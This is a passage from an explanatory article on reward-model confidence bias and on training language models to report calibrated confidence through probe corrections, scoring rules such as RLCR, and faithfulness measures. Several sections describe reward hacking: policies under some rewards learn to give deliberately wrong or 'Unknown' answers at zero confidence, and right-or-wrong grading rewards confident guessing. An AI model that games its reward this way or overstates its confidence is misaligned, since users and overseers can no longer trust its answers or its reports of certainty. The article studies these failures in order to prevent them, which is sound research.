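| 1 | 1.5 / −1.5 | −1.0 / −1.0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 / −2.5 | −2.5 / −0.5 |

Model A starts with a large bias along the probe direction, and its knowledge lies in other directions. Without a correction, it always scores high confidence higher. Once the bias is removed, its scores depend on its knowledge. Model B's knowledge lies along the probe direction, so its preferences are already right without a correction, and fully removing that component makes it always score low confidence higher. At a strength of 1.5, the correction reverses the component along the probe direction, and both models always score low confidence higher.

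A developer can't tell in advance which of these a real reward model resembles. Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B were trained with the same procedure from different language models, yet they need different correction strengths. To choose the strength, a developer needs questions with known answers, preferably separate from those used to report the result.

### What benchmark accuracy leaves open

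The hedging correction did little harm to the models' general ability to rank answers. Fein and colleagues report an average RewardBench2 accuracy of 70.1 percent before and after, although their figures for the individual models average 69.8 percent after the correction. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points, and no other model changed by more than 0.6. The formal test was lenient, since it only ruled out losses of 5 points or more, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

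Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but policy training also depends on their scale. In one Skywork model, the correction shrank the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 points. Dividing every reward by four has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ by four, so a policy trained on the corrected reward would probably stay closer to its reference model. It might become less overconfident only because it had changed less. A fair comparison would adjust $\beta$ to offset the change in reward scale.

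No such comparison exists yet. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy with either the hedging correction or the confidence correction. They tried best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, but only with a similar probe for length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no score computed on a fixed set of benchmark answers can fill this gap. Their argument can be applied to confidence. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's assertiveness $a$, length $l$ and true quality $q$, which follow a joint normal distribution across the reference policy's answers. Removing assertiveness from the reward then changes the trained policy's average quality and length by

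$$\Delta q = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,q)}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta l = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,l)}{\beta}.$$

The correction helps if the policy's assertive answers tend to be worse than its others, but makes the policy worse if they tend to be better, because the reward for assertiveness had been favoring good answers. If hedged answers are longer, the correction also makes the policy's answers longer, replacing one bias with another. The covariances of assertiveness with quality and with length depend on the policy's own answers, so a benchmark of other models' answers gives the same result whichever of these conditions holds, even if the developer knows the true quality of each answer.

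Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend running a policy against the reward model with and without the correction, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) of its answers. They found that none of the 30 published works on reward bias they surveyed measured the resulting policy's confidence, though Leng and colleagues did so for PPO-M and PPO-C.

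### Retraining on rewritten pairs

A developer who can fine-tune the reward model can also use counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used it to counter bias toward length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They selected preference pairs in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen answer. They used 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each feature.

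To test four reward models, the researchers made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and compared the models' choices with the majority vote of three people. On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4 percent of pairs before retraining and 32.5 percent afterwards. The paper calls this disagreement miscalibration, but it is unrelated to stated confidence. The models' scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

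| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain, and the researchers themselves supplied the human judgments on vagueness. They attribute the increases for sycophancy and lists to overcorrection, because the models had favored these features no more than people did before retraining.

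Confidence wasn't among the features, and the results for vagueness may not carry over to it, because an answer can be specific and still express doubt, as in "I'm not certain, but I think it's Dodoma." Training against vagueness could strengthen the penalty on hedges if GPT-4o tends to add hedges when it makes an answer vaguer.

Applying the same method to confidence would mean making rejected answers more assertive. The reward model could then reduce its loss by penalizing assertiveness everywhere, including in correct answers. A safer training set would follow the order that Fein and colleagues propose and include pairs in which an unhedged right answer beats a hedged right one, a hedged right answer beats an unhedged wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer beats an unhedged wrong one. A reward model couldn't fit all three kinds of pair by rewarding or penalizing hedges in general. The developer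 would need verified answers both to build these pairs and to evaluate the result, because agreement with human raters is a poor target when the raters have a confidence bias.

### Fitting a curve to the rewards

Post-hoc reward calibration corrects a reward model's scores without changing its weights. Huang and colleagues developed it in 2025 to correct length bias. The method fits a smooth curve to the rewards of many answers plotted against their length, then subtracts the part of each reward that the curve predicts from length. To correct confidence bias, a developer could replace length with an assertiveness score.

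When Fein and colleagues tested the calibration method on answers pooled across many prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and there the average correlation was 0.10 without the calibration and 0.116 with it. Their length probe reduced that correlation to 0.035.

Given 64 answers to each math problem, the reward models selected a correct one 62.1 percent of the time without a correction, 61.2 percent with the calibration and 62.8 percent with the probe. Nearly all of the probe's gain came from DeBERTa. The calibration lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model by 3.6 points.

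A pooled curve can fail because it mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts. This could also happen with confidence. If answers to difficult questions contain more hedges and also get lower rewards, the curve would attribute some of the effect of difficulty to hedging, and the correction would add too much reward to hedged answers. Assertiveness is also harder to measure than length, and the scoring models that Ghafouri and colleagues trained were least reliable on less assertive text. Fein and colleagues compared the two methods only on length, so neither problem has been measured for tone.

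### The warning from length bias

Length bias shows what can happen when developers overcorrect a bias. Fein and colleagues compared each reward model's accuracy on math problems using two versions of the correct solution, a concise one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. The incorrect solution had about 180 words.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, with the length probe removed |
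|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa prefers long answers. The newer models, whose developers selected training data to avoid that preference, more often choose a short wrong solution over a long right one. AllenAI's model loses 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution is padded, slightly more than when a correct answer is hedged. Overcorrecting confidence bias could similarly lead a reward model to prefer hedged wrong answers to unhedged right ones.

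The direction of a bias can also depend on the kind of question. On RewardBench2, the same newer models gave longer answers higher rewards, with correlations between length and reward from 0.27 to 0.47. Removing the length probe, which came from math problems, raised the correlation for AllenAI's model from 0.37 to 0.44. Removing a hedging probe built from short factual answers could likewise worsen the bias on medical advice or essays.

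Penalizing length can also make overconfidence worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56 to 41 percent, and the AUROC of the policy's confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels.

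The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedges because they make answers longer. At the strongest setting, the penalty for a ten-token hedge is 0.8 points, whether or not the doubt is justified. But most of the added overconfidence came from the loss of accuracy, which may have had other causes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that score and answer length would have judged the correction a success.

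## Rewarding accurate probabilities with scoring rules

When a question has a known answer, a developer can check the policy's answer against it instead of asking raters which answer they prefer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This keeps the raters' confidence bias out of training, but it doesn't reward the policy for stating its confidence accurately.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favor guessing

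A policy with a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly has an expected reward of 0.3 if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know," so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so "I'm certain it's Dodoma" and "Dodoma, but that's a guess" are rewarded equally.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this with an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. Under right-or-wrong grading, which most benchmarks use, a model that always guesses when unsure scores higher than a similar model that signals its uncertainty correctly. As an illustration, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

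Kalai and colleagues argue that extra tests for false statements won't solve the problem while the main benchmarks still penalize uncertainty. They want to change how those benchmarks are scored. Otherwise, training a policy to express uncertainty will lower its leaderboard ranking.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show the effect on confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with right-or-wrong rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The trained model answered 63.0 percent correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 1, so it must have claimed almost full confidence on every question.

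### Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the policy states a probability $q$ along with its answer. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of the stated probability. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$.

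If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated probability, and it is zero when $q = p$, so the policy does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If Dodoma has a 60 percent chance of being correct given what the policy has learned, and Dar es Salaam 40 percent, then the average reward is 0.36 for "Dodoma, 60 percent", 0.16 for "Dar es Salaam, 40 percent", and −0.20 for "Dar es Salaam, 100 percent".

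A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the stated probability $q$ equals the true one. Examples are the Brier score and the log score, which is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. But a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that the policy will try to answer correctly. The table shows expected rewards when the policy's best answer has a 30 percent chance of being right.

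| Reward | Best answer, stated at 30% | Best answer, stated at 100% | Surely wrong answer, stated at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness and log score | −0.31 | −∞ | 0 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, the policy gets a higher reward for giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence than for giving an answer it is unsure of. The policy would then be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would be useless. Adding a reward for correctness solves this problem for the Brier score but not for the log score.

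The log score has no lower limit. A right answer stated at 1 percent confidence has a log score of −4.6, which a correctness reward of 1 can't offset. Under RLCR, a right answer stated at zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer at that confidence, so a right answer never earns less than a wrong one.

More generally, let $S(q,c)$ be the penalty from a proper scoring rule and $\lambda$ the reward for a right answer. A policy that reports honestly expects

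$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0), \qquad W'(p) = \lambda - \big[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\big].$$

The derivative is this simple because $q = p$ is the best report, so a small change in the report has no first-order effect. Raising the chance of being right never lowers the expected reward if the bracket never exceeds $\lambda$. For the Brier score, the bracket is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. With $\lambda = 1$, raising the chance of being right lowers the expected reward until that chance reaches about 27 percent, and an honest answer has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only above about 65 percent. A larger $\lambda$ lowers both thresholds but never removes them.

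### The same reward from risk thresholds

The RLCR reward also follows from a way of grading exams. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, start from a scheme by Kalai and colleagues in which each question comes with a stated confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a threshold of 75 percent, a mistake loses 3 points.

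Multiplying all the payoffs by $1-t$ leaves the best choice unchanged. A right answer then earns $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$, and abstaining 0. If the policy has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected value of $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$, so it should answer only if $p$ is above the threshold $t$.

Now suppose the policy states a probability $q$ once, without knowing the threshold, and the system shows its answer only when $t$ is below $q$. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average payoffs are

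$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \ \text{ if right}, \qquad \int_0^q (-t)\,dt = -\tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \ \text{ if wrong}.$$

Doubling them gives $2q - q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for an incorrect one, which is the RLCR reward. We can therefore think of RLCR as rewarding a policy for serving users with every level of caution, where each user sees the answer only if the policy's stated probability is high enough for them.

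Wu and colleagues first tried putting a random threshold in each training prompt, but the policy refused about equally often whatever the threshold was. It refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where mistakes carried no penalty. Training the policy to state a probability and applying the threshold afterwards worked much better. It also lets each user choose a threshold without retraining.

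Thresholds can be given different weights. Putting more weight on those near 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues also tried, produces a bounded version of the log score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that with any non-negative weighting that has a finite average, neither misreporting confidence nor deliberately giving a wrong answer raises the expected reward. A developer can therefore choose a reward by deciding which users matter most. A medical service, for instance, might put more weight on high thresholds.

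### Calibration and accuracy after RLCR

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Two paragraphs contain the facts needed for each answer. They removed neither, one or both of these, each for a third of the questions, so the model could answer many questions only from memory or by guessing. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, listed reasons it might be wrong, and then gave a probability that its answer was correct.

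They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it hadn't trained on, covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense. One comparison method used a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the correctness-only policy's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
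| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. AUROC also rose, so the policy got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whereas PPO-M and PPO-C mostly lowered all confidence scores by a similar amount. On the other datasets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is a large improvement, but a 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy can still mislead a reader. When the policy answered the same question several times on these datasets, its probabilities for conflicting answers often added up to more than 1.

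Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR policy to skip the list of reasons it might be wrong, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the list to the correctness-only policy reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on mathematics gave a less favorable result. The policy gave generic reasons for its doubt, so Damani and colleagues tried a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by a critique from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

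| Training on mathematics | Math: accuracy | Five other datasets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 47.8% |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 50.9% |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 43.8% |

The warm-up improved calibration both in mathematics and outside it, where ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18. A developer who looked only at ECE and AUROC would have chosen the policy trained with it, but that policy's accuracy outside mathematics was 7 points lower than with RLCR alone and below the untrained model's. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

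Wu and colleagues used the same reward with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and harder math problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 competition problems, AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after correctness-only training, and accuracy was slightly higher (39.5 versus 36.1 percent). A smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.56 to 0.18.

They then tested the policy, which had trained only on mathematics, on factual questions from SimpleQA. Its smoothed ECE was 0.46, down from 0.82 for the untrained model. They describe this as on par with much larger models of 2025 such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.45. But the policy answered only 6 percent of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 implies that it claimed about 50 percent confidence on average. Its AUROC of 0.70 is more encouraging, because it shows that the policy had learned something general about which answers to doubt, even though it was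 still far too confident overall.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A developer can avoid rewarding deliberate errors by not rewarding the answer at all. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the policy answer first, then treat that answer as fixed. Training rewards only the confidence score that follows, so the policy can't increase its reward by changing its answer. This makes the log score safe to use without a correctness reward.

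The log score penalizes extreme overconfidence more than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 90 to 99 percent increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100 percent the log penalty would be infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap the probabilities just short of 0 and 1.

They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and report substantially better calibration, including on multiple-choice questions about medicine and common sense that were outside the training data. Training took seven days on one Nvidia A40 GPU. Prompting takes much less compute. In the same study, asking the model before this training for several candidate answers, with a confidence for each, cut ECE from 0.346 to 0.161 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.667, though accuracy fell from 63 to 60 percent.

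Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, get a similar training signal without reinforcement learning. When a language model is about to write its confidence, it has a probability for every number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner reads off these probabilities and computes the expected Brier score over all of them:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing $i$ percent and $c$ again marks whether the answer was correct. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

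ConfTuner updates all 101 confidence values on every example, while reinforcement learning can reward only the values the policy writes. Rarely used values still change slowly because the direct update to each value's logit is proportional to its current probability.

The method needs little data or computing time. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took four minutes on four A40 GPUs. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training.

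| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Some failures don't show up in the averages. Qwen's ECE on grade-school math didn't change, and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require implicit reasoning, stayed close to 0.5. Qwen also remained very overconfident on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.42.

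Li and colleagues also asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in words, and it produced phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken." GPT-4o then estimated the confidence that each phrase implied. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.682 and an ECE of 0.148, compared with 0.624 and 0.191 for the untrained model's phrases. Training on numerical confidence therefore improved the wording too, though the untrained model was already better calibrated in words than in numbers. Human readers might interpret the phrases differently from GPT-4o.

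### When a reward makes wrong answers pay

Damani and colleagues tried rewards that create an incentive to answer wrongly but found no clear evidence that policies exploit it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, the 2026 comparison, found such evidence by training Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards and splitting the test questions by difficulty. The table shows accuracy. The HotpotQA columns use a version with missing paragraphs, and DeepMath and BigMath are sets of math problems.

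| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
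| Correctness and log score divided by 5.3 | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |

When trained with the Brier score alone, the policy stopped giving right answers altogether. Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR also lowered accuracy. An answer with an honest confidence of $p$ then earns $2p^2 - p$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. As this predicts, the policy lost proportionally more accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones. Some policies answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

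Doubling the penalty wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but hardly affected it on BigMath, and the researchers don't yet know why the damage differed so much. A developer who tested such a reward only on BigMath would have thought it safe.

The last row shows that the log score can work if its weight is small enough. Dividing it by 5.3 leaves the policy with an incentive to answer wrongly only when its chance of being right is below about 1.3 percent. The resulting policy was about as accurate as one trained for correctness alone.

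Rewards can also differ in whether they punish overconfidence or underconfidence more. Under RLCR, a policy with a 70 percent chance of being right loses 0.04 in expected reward if it states either 90 percent or 50 percent instead of 70. The comparison includes a hybrid reward that gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Under the hybrid, the same policy loses 0.13 by stating 90 percent and 0.05 by stating 50 percent. Policies trained with rewards of this kind tended to be less overconfident, as intended. But on easy DeepMath problems, training with the hybrid gave only 33 percent accuracy, compared with 51 percent for RLCR. In theory the hybrid gives no reason to answer wrongly, but a good incentive doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

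### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to reduce the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar questions. Their policy states two numbers: confidence $a$ in its answer and confidence $r$ in the reasoning that led to it. The reward starts from the RLCR formula and subtracts

$$\lambda_{+}(a-r)^2 \ \text{ if right}, \qquad \lambda_{-}\,r^2 \ \text{ if wrong}.$$

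A correct answer gets the highest reward when the two numbers agree, and a wrong answer gets a larger penalty if the policy expressed high confidence in its reasoning.

Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six other datasets. Each cell lists the results for correctness-only training, RLCR and RL-ARC, in that order.

| Model | Math accuracy (%) | Accuracy elsewhere (%) | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
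|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 / 54.8 / 56.5 | 47.6 / 46.0 / 47.3 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 / 66.0 / 66.1 | 47.2 / 51.0 / 51.6 | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.66 / 0.69 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5 / 52.1 / 56.7 | 40.5 / 42.1 / 43.3 | 0.53 / 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.52 / 0.64 / 0.64 |

RLCR reduced accuracy more here than in the experiments by Damani and colleagues. The Llama model lost over 7 points in mathematics, and RL-ARC recovered more than half of that. RL-ARC also had a lower ECE than RLCR on unfamiliar questions for all three models, but it improved AUROC for only one. Most of its advantage in calibration therefore comes from stating lower confidence in general, which helps when a policy is overconfident.

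RL-ARC's reward formula also favors understated confidence. With both weights set to 1, a policy with a 50 percent chance of being right earns the most reward by stating 40 percent confidence in its answer and 20 percent in its reasoning, so the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. This could make a policy underconfident on questions where RLCR is already well calibrated.

An ablation raises a further doubt about how the method works. Using only the penalty on wrong answers gave the lowest ECE (0.15), but with that penalty alone, the policy's best strategy is to state zero confidence in its reasoning and report its answer confidence exactly as it would under RLCR. The improvement probably comes from the two confidence values moving together during training, and it might fade if the policy learned to set them independently.

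### Answers that nobody can check

All these methods require a way to check whether an answer is right. HotpotQA answers must match a reference word for word, and software can check a numerical answer to a math problem. Damani and colleagues kept only math problems with numerical answers because mistakes by the checker could destabilize training. Such mistakes also affect the probabilities a policy learns to state, because it can learn only the chance that the checker will accept its answer. If a checker rejects one right answer in ten, a policy that is always right will learn to state 90 percent confidence.

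The consequences are worse when the labels come from raters who trust a confident tone. Crowdworkers in the Hosking experiment missed most of the factual errors in authoritative texts. A policy trained on their labels would score highest on average by stating about 98 percent confidence that such a text contains no factual errors, when the researchers' checks imply about 75 percent. A developer who also used crowdworkers' labels to measure ECE would find it close to zero despite this overconfidence. Claim checking can supply better labels, though the checks can also be wrong.

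Most preference data concerns requests with no single right answer, so developers usually train chat models against a reward model as well. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus of $b \times q$ for stating confidence $q$. The expected reward becomes $2pq - q^2 + bq$, which is highest at $q = p + b/2$. With $b = 0.4$, a policy that should state 60 percent would state 80 percent. A scoring rule therefore only partly offsets the reward model's confidence bias, and the remaining error depends on how the developer weights the two rewards. None of the experiments above combined a scoring rule with a reward model.

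The rewards also depend on the stated probability, not on how confident the answer sounds. Under RLCR, "It's definitely Dar es Salaam" earns the same reward as "It might be Dar es Salaam" if both state a probability of 30 percent. A reward model that penalizes hedging would favor the first version, which would mislead a user who never saw the number.

Extending the method to long answers means scoring many claims instead of one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues took a first step with questions that have several correct answers, where the policy states its confidence in each answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that adds a confidence score to each sentence and applies a log reward based on whether the sentence is judged factually correct.

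Wu and colleagues tried to avoid using labels for individual claims. Their policy splits a math solution into steps and states a confidence for each, but training uses only the final answer. The step scores are combined into one probability, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest, and the RLCR reward is applied to the result. With multiplication, a wrong ten-step solution can get an appropriately low overall probability of 11 percent even though the policy states 80 percent confidence in every step. With the lowest score, the policy must mark at least one step as doubtful to get a low overall probability.

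GPT-5 then judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME. AUROC was 0.62 for the untrained model, 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest score. Smoothed ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.31 and 0.26 respectively, so confidence in the steps was still far from calibrated. The approach also needs a final answer that shows whether the reasoning worked, and biographies and medical advice don't have one.

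Even with a perfect label for every claim, the developer would have to decide how to combine the rewards. A claim with probability $p$ of being true, reported honestly, earns $p^2$ on average, which is never negative. If the reward is the sum over all claims, the policy gains by adding more claims, even ones with a 10 percent chance of being true, as long as it marks them as unlikely. If the reward is the average, the policy gains by stating only its most certain claim. A workable reward would need some measure of which claims the reader wants.

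A question such as whether to accept a job offer may have no correct answer to use as $c$, so this kind of scoring rule doesn't apply. A developer would then need another standard for how sure the answer should sound, such as the model's intrinsic confidence, which is how consistently it gives the same advice when asked repeatedly.

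## Rewarding hedges that match the model's own uncertainty

A developer can estimate a model's intrinsic confidence from its repeated answers, without knowing which answer is right. The model expresses faithful uncertainty if its wording conveys the same level of confidence.

Faithfulness, or matching hedges to the model's own uncertainty, is a different standard from calibration. Suppose a model names Dar es Salaam every time it is asked for Tanzania's capital. Stating that answer firmly is faithful because the model gives it consistently, but badly miscalibrated because the answer expresses full confidence and is always wrong. Adding "I'm not certain" would improve the calibration but make the answer less faithful.

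Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will remove them. They argue that a model may be unable to identify which of its answers are wrong, but the answer it would give if asked again depends only on the model, so training could in principle teach it to report this accurately. The usual alternative, refusing whenever the model is unsure, also withholds correct answers. In their simulation, a model got 25 percent of questions wrong and had confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5 percent meant withholding 52 percent of its correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers while warning the reader that they may be wrong.

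The argument works only if consistent answers are more likely to be true, which they often are. In the TriviaQA experiment by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong much better than the model's stated scores did. But preference training can distort this signal. In the earlier Tanzania example, the optimal policy after RLHF stated Dar es Salaam nearly six times as often as it suggested Dodoma. Its intrinsic confidence in the wrong capital would be about 0.85, so a faithful hedge would be "very likely." Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that post-training makes models more overconfident. Faithful hedges added after RLHF may therefore accurately reflect confidence that the training has biased.

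### The faithfulness measure

For an answer with $N$ claims, let $D_i$ be the decisiveness of claim $i$ and $C_i$ the model's intrinsic confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |D_i - C_i|.$$

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) estimate both quantities with a language model as judge. The judge splits an answer into claims and scores how certain each one sounds, guided by a few scored examples. To estimate $C$, they sample 20 more answers to the same question and ask the judge whether each is consistent with the claim. A consistent answer counts as 1, an inconsistent one as 0 and an unclear one as a half. If 8 of the 20 are consistent with "The capital is Dodoma" and 12 are not, $C$ is 0.4.

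The table works through an answer with three claims, before and after softening the second.

| Claim | Intrinsic confidence | Decisiveness | Gap | Softened decisiveness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| $F$ | | | 0.82 | | 0.97 |

Even a perfectly faithful model would score below 1, because 20 samples give only a rough estimate of the rate of agreement. When the true rate is 0.5, the standard error is 0.11. With confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling error alone would lower the average score to roughly 0.93.

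Averaging $F$ over all questions can hide a model's failure to express doubt. Suppose a model always sounds certain. It gives the same answer every time on 90 questions, but its confidence is only 0.1 on 10 others. Its average $F$ is still 0.91. Researchers therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, averages $F$ within each band and then gives every band equal weight. Weighting the two confidence levels in this example equally would lower the score to 0.55.

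Yona and colleagues give 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models, and treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain. But if a model gives every claim the same decisiveness $d$, and its confidence values cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d),$$

which reaches 0.75 at $d = 0.5$. A model that put "possibly" before every claim would outscore the leading models, even though its hedges would tell a reader nothing. A score near 0.75 is therefore impressive only if there is separate evidence that the hedges vary with the model's confidence.

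### Fine-tuning on matched hedges

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) proposes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which fine-tunes a model on its own answers with suitable hedges added. FUT needs a set of questions, but no ratings or answer key.

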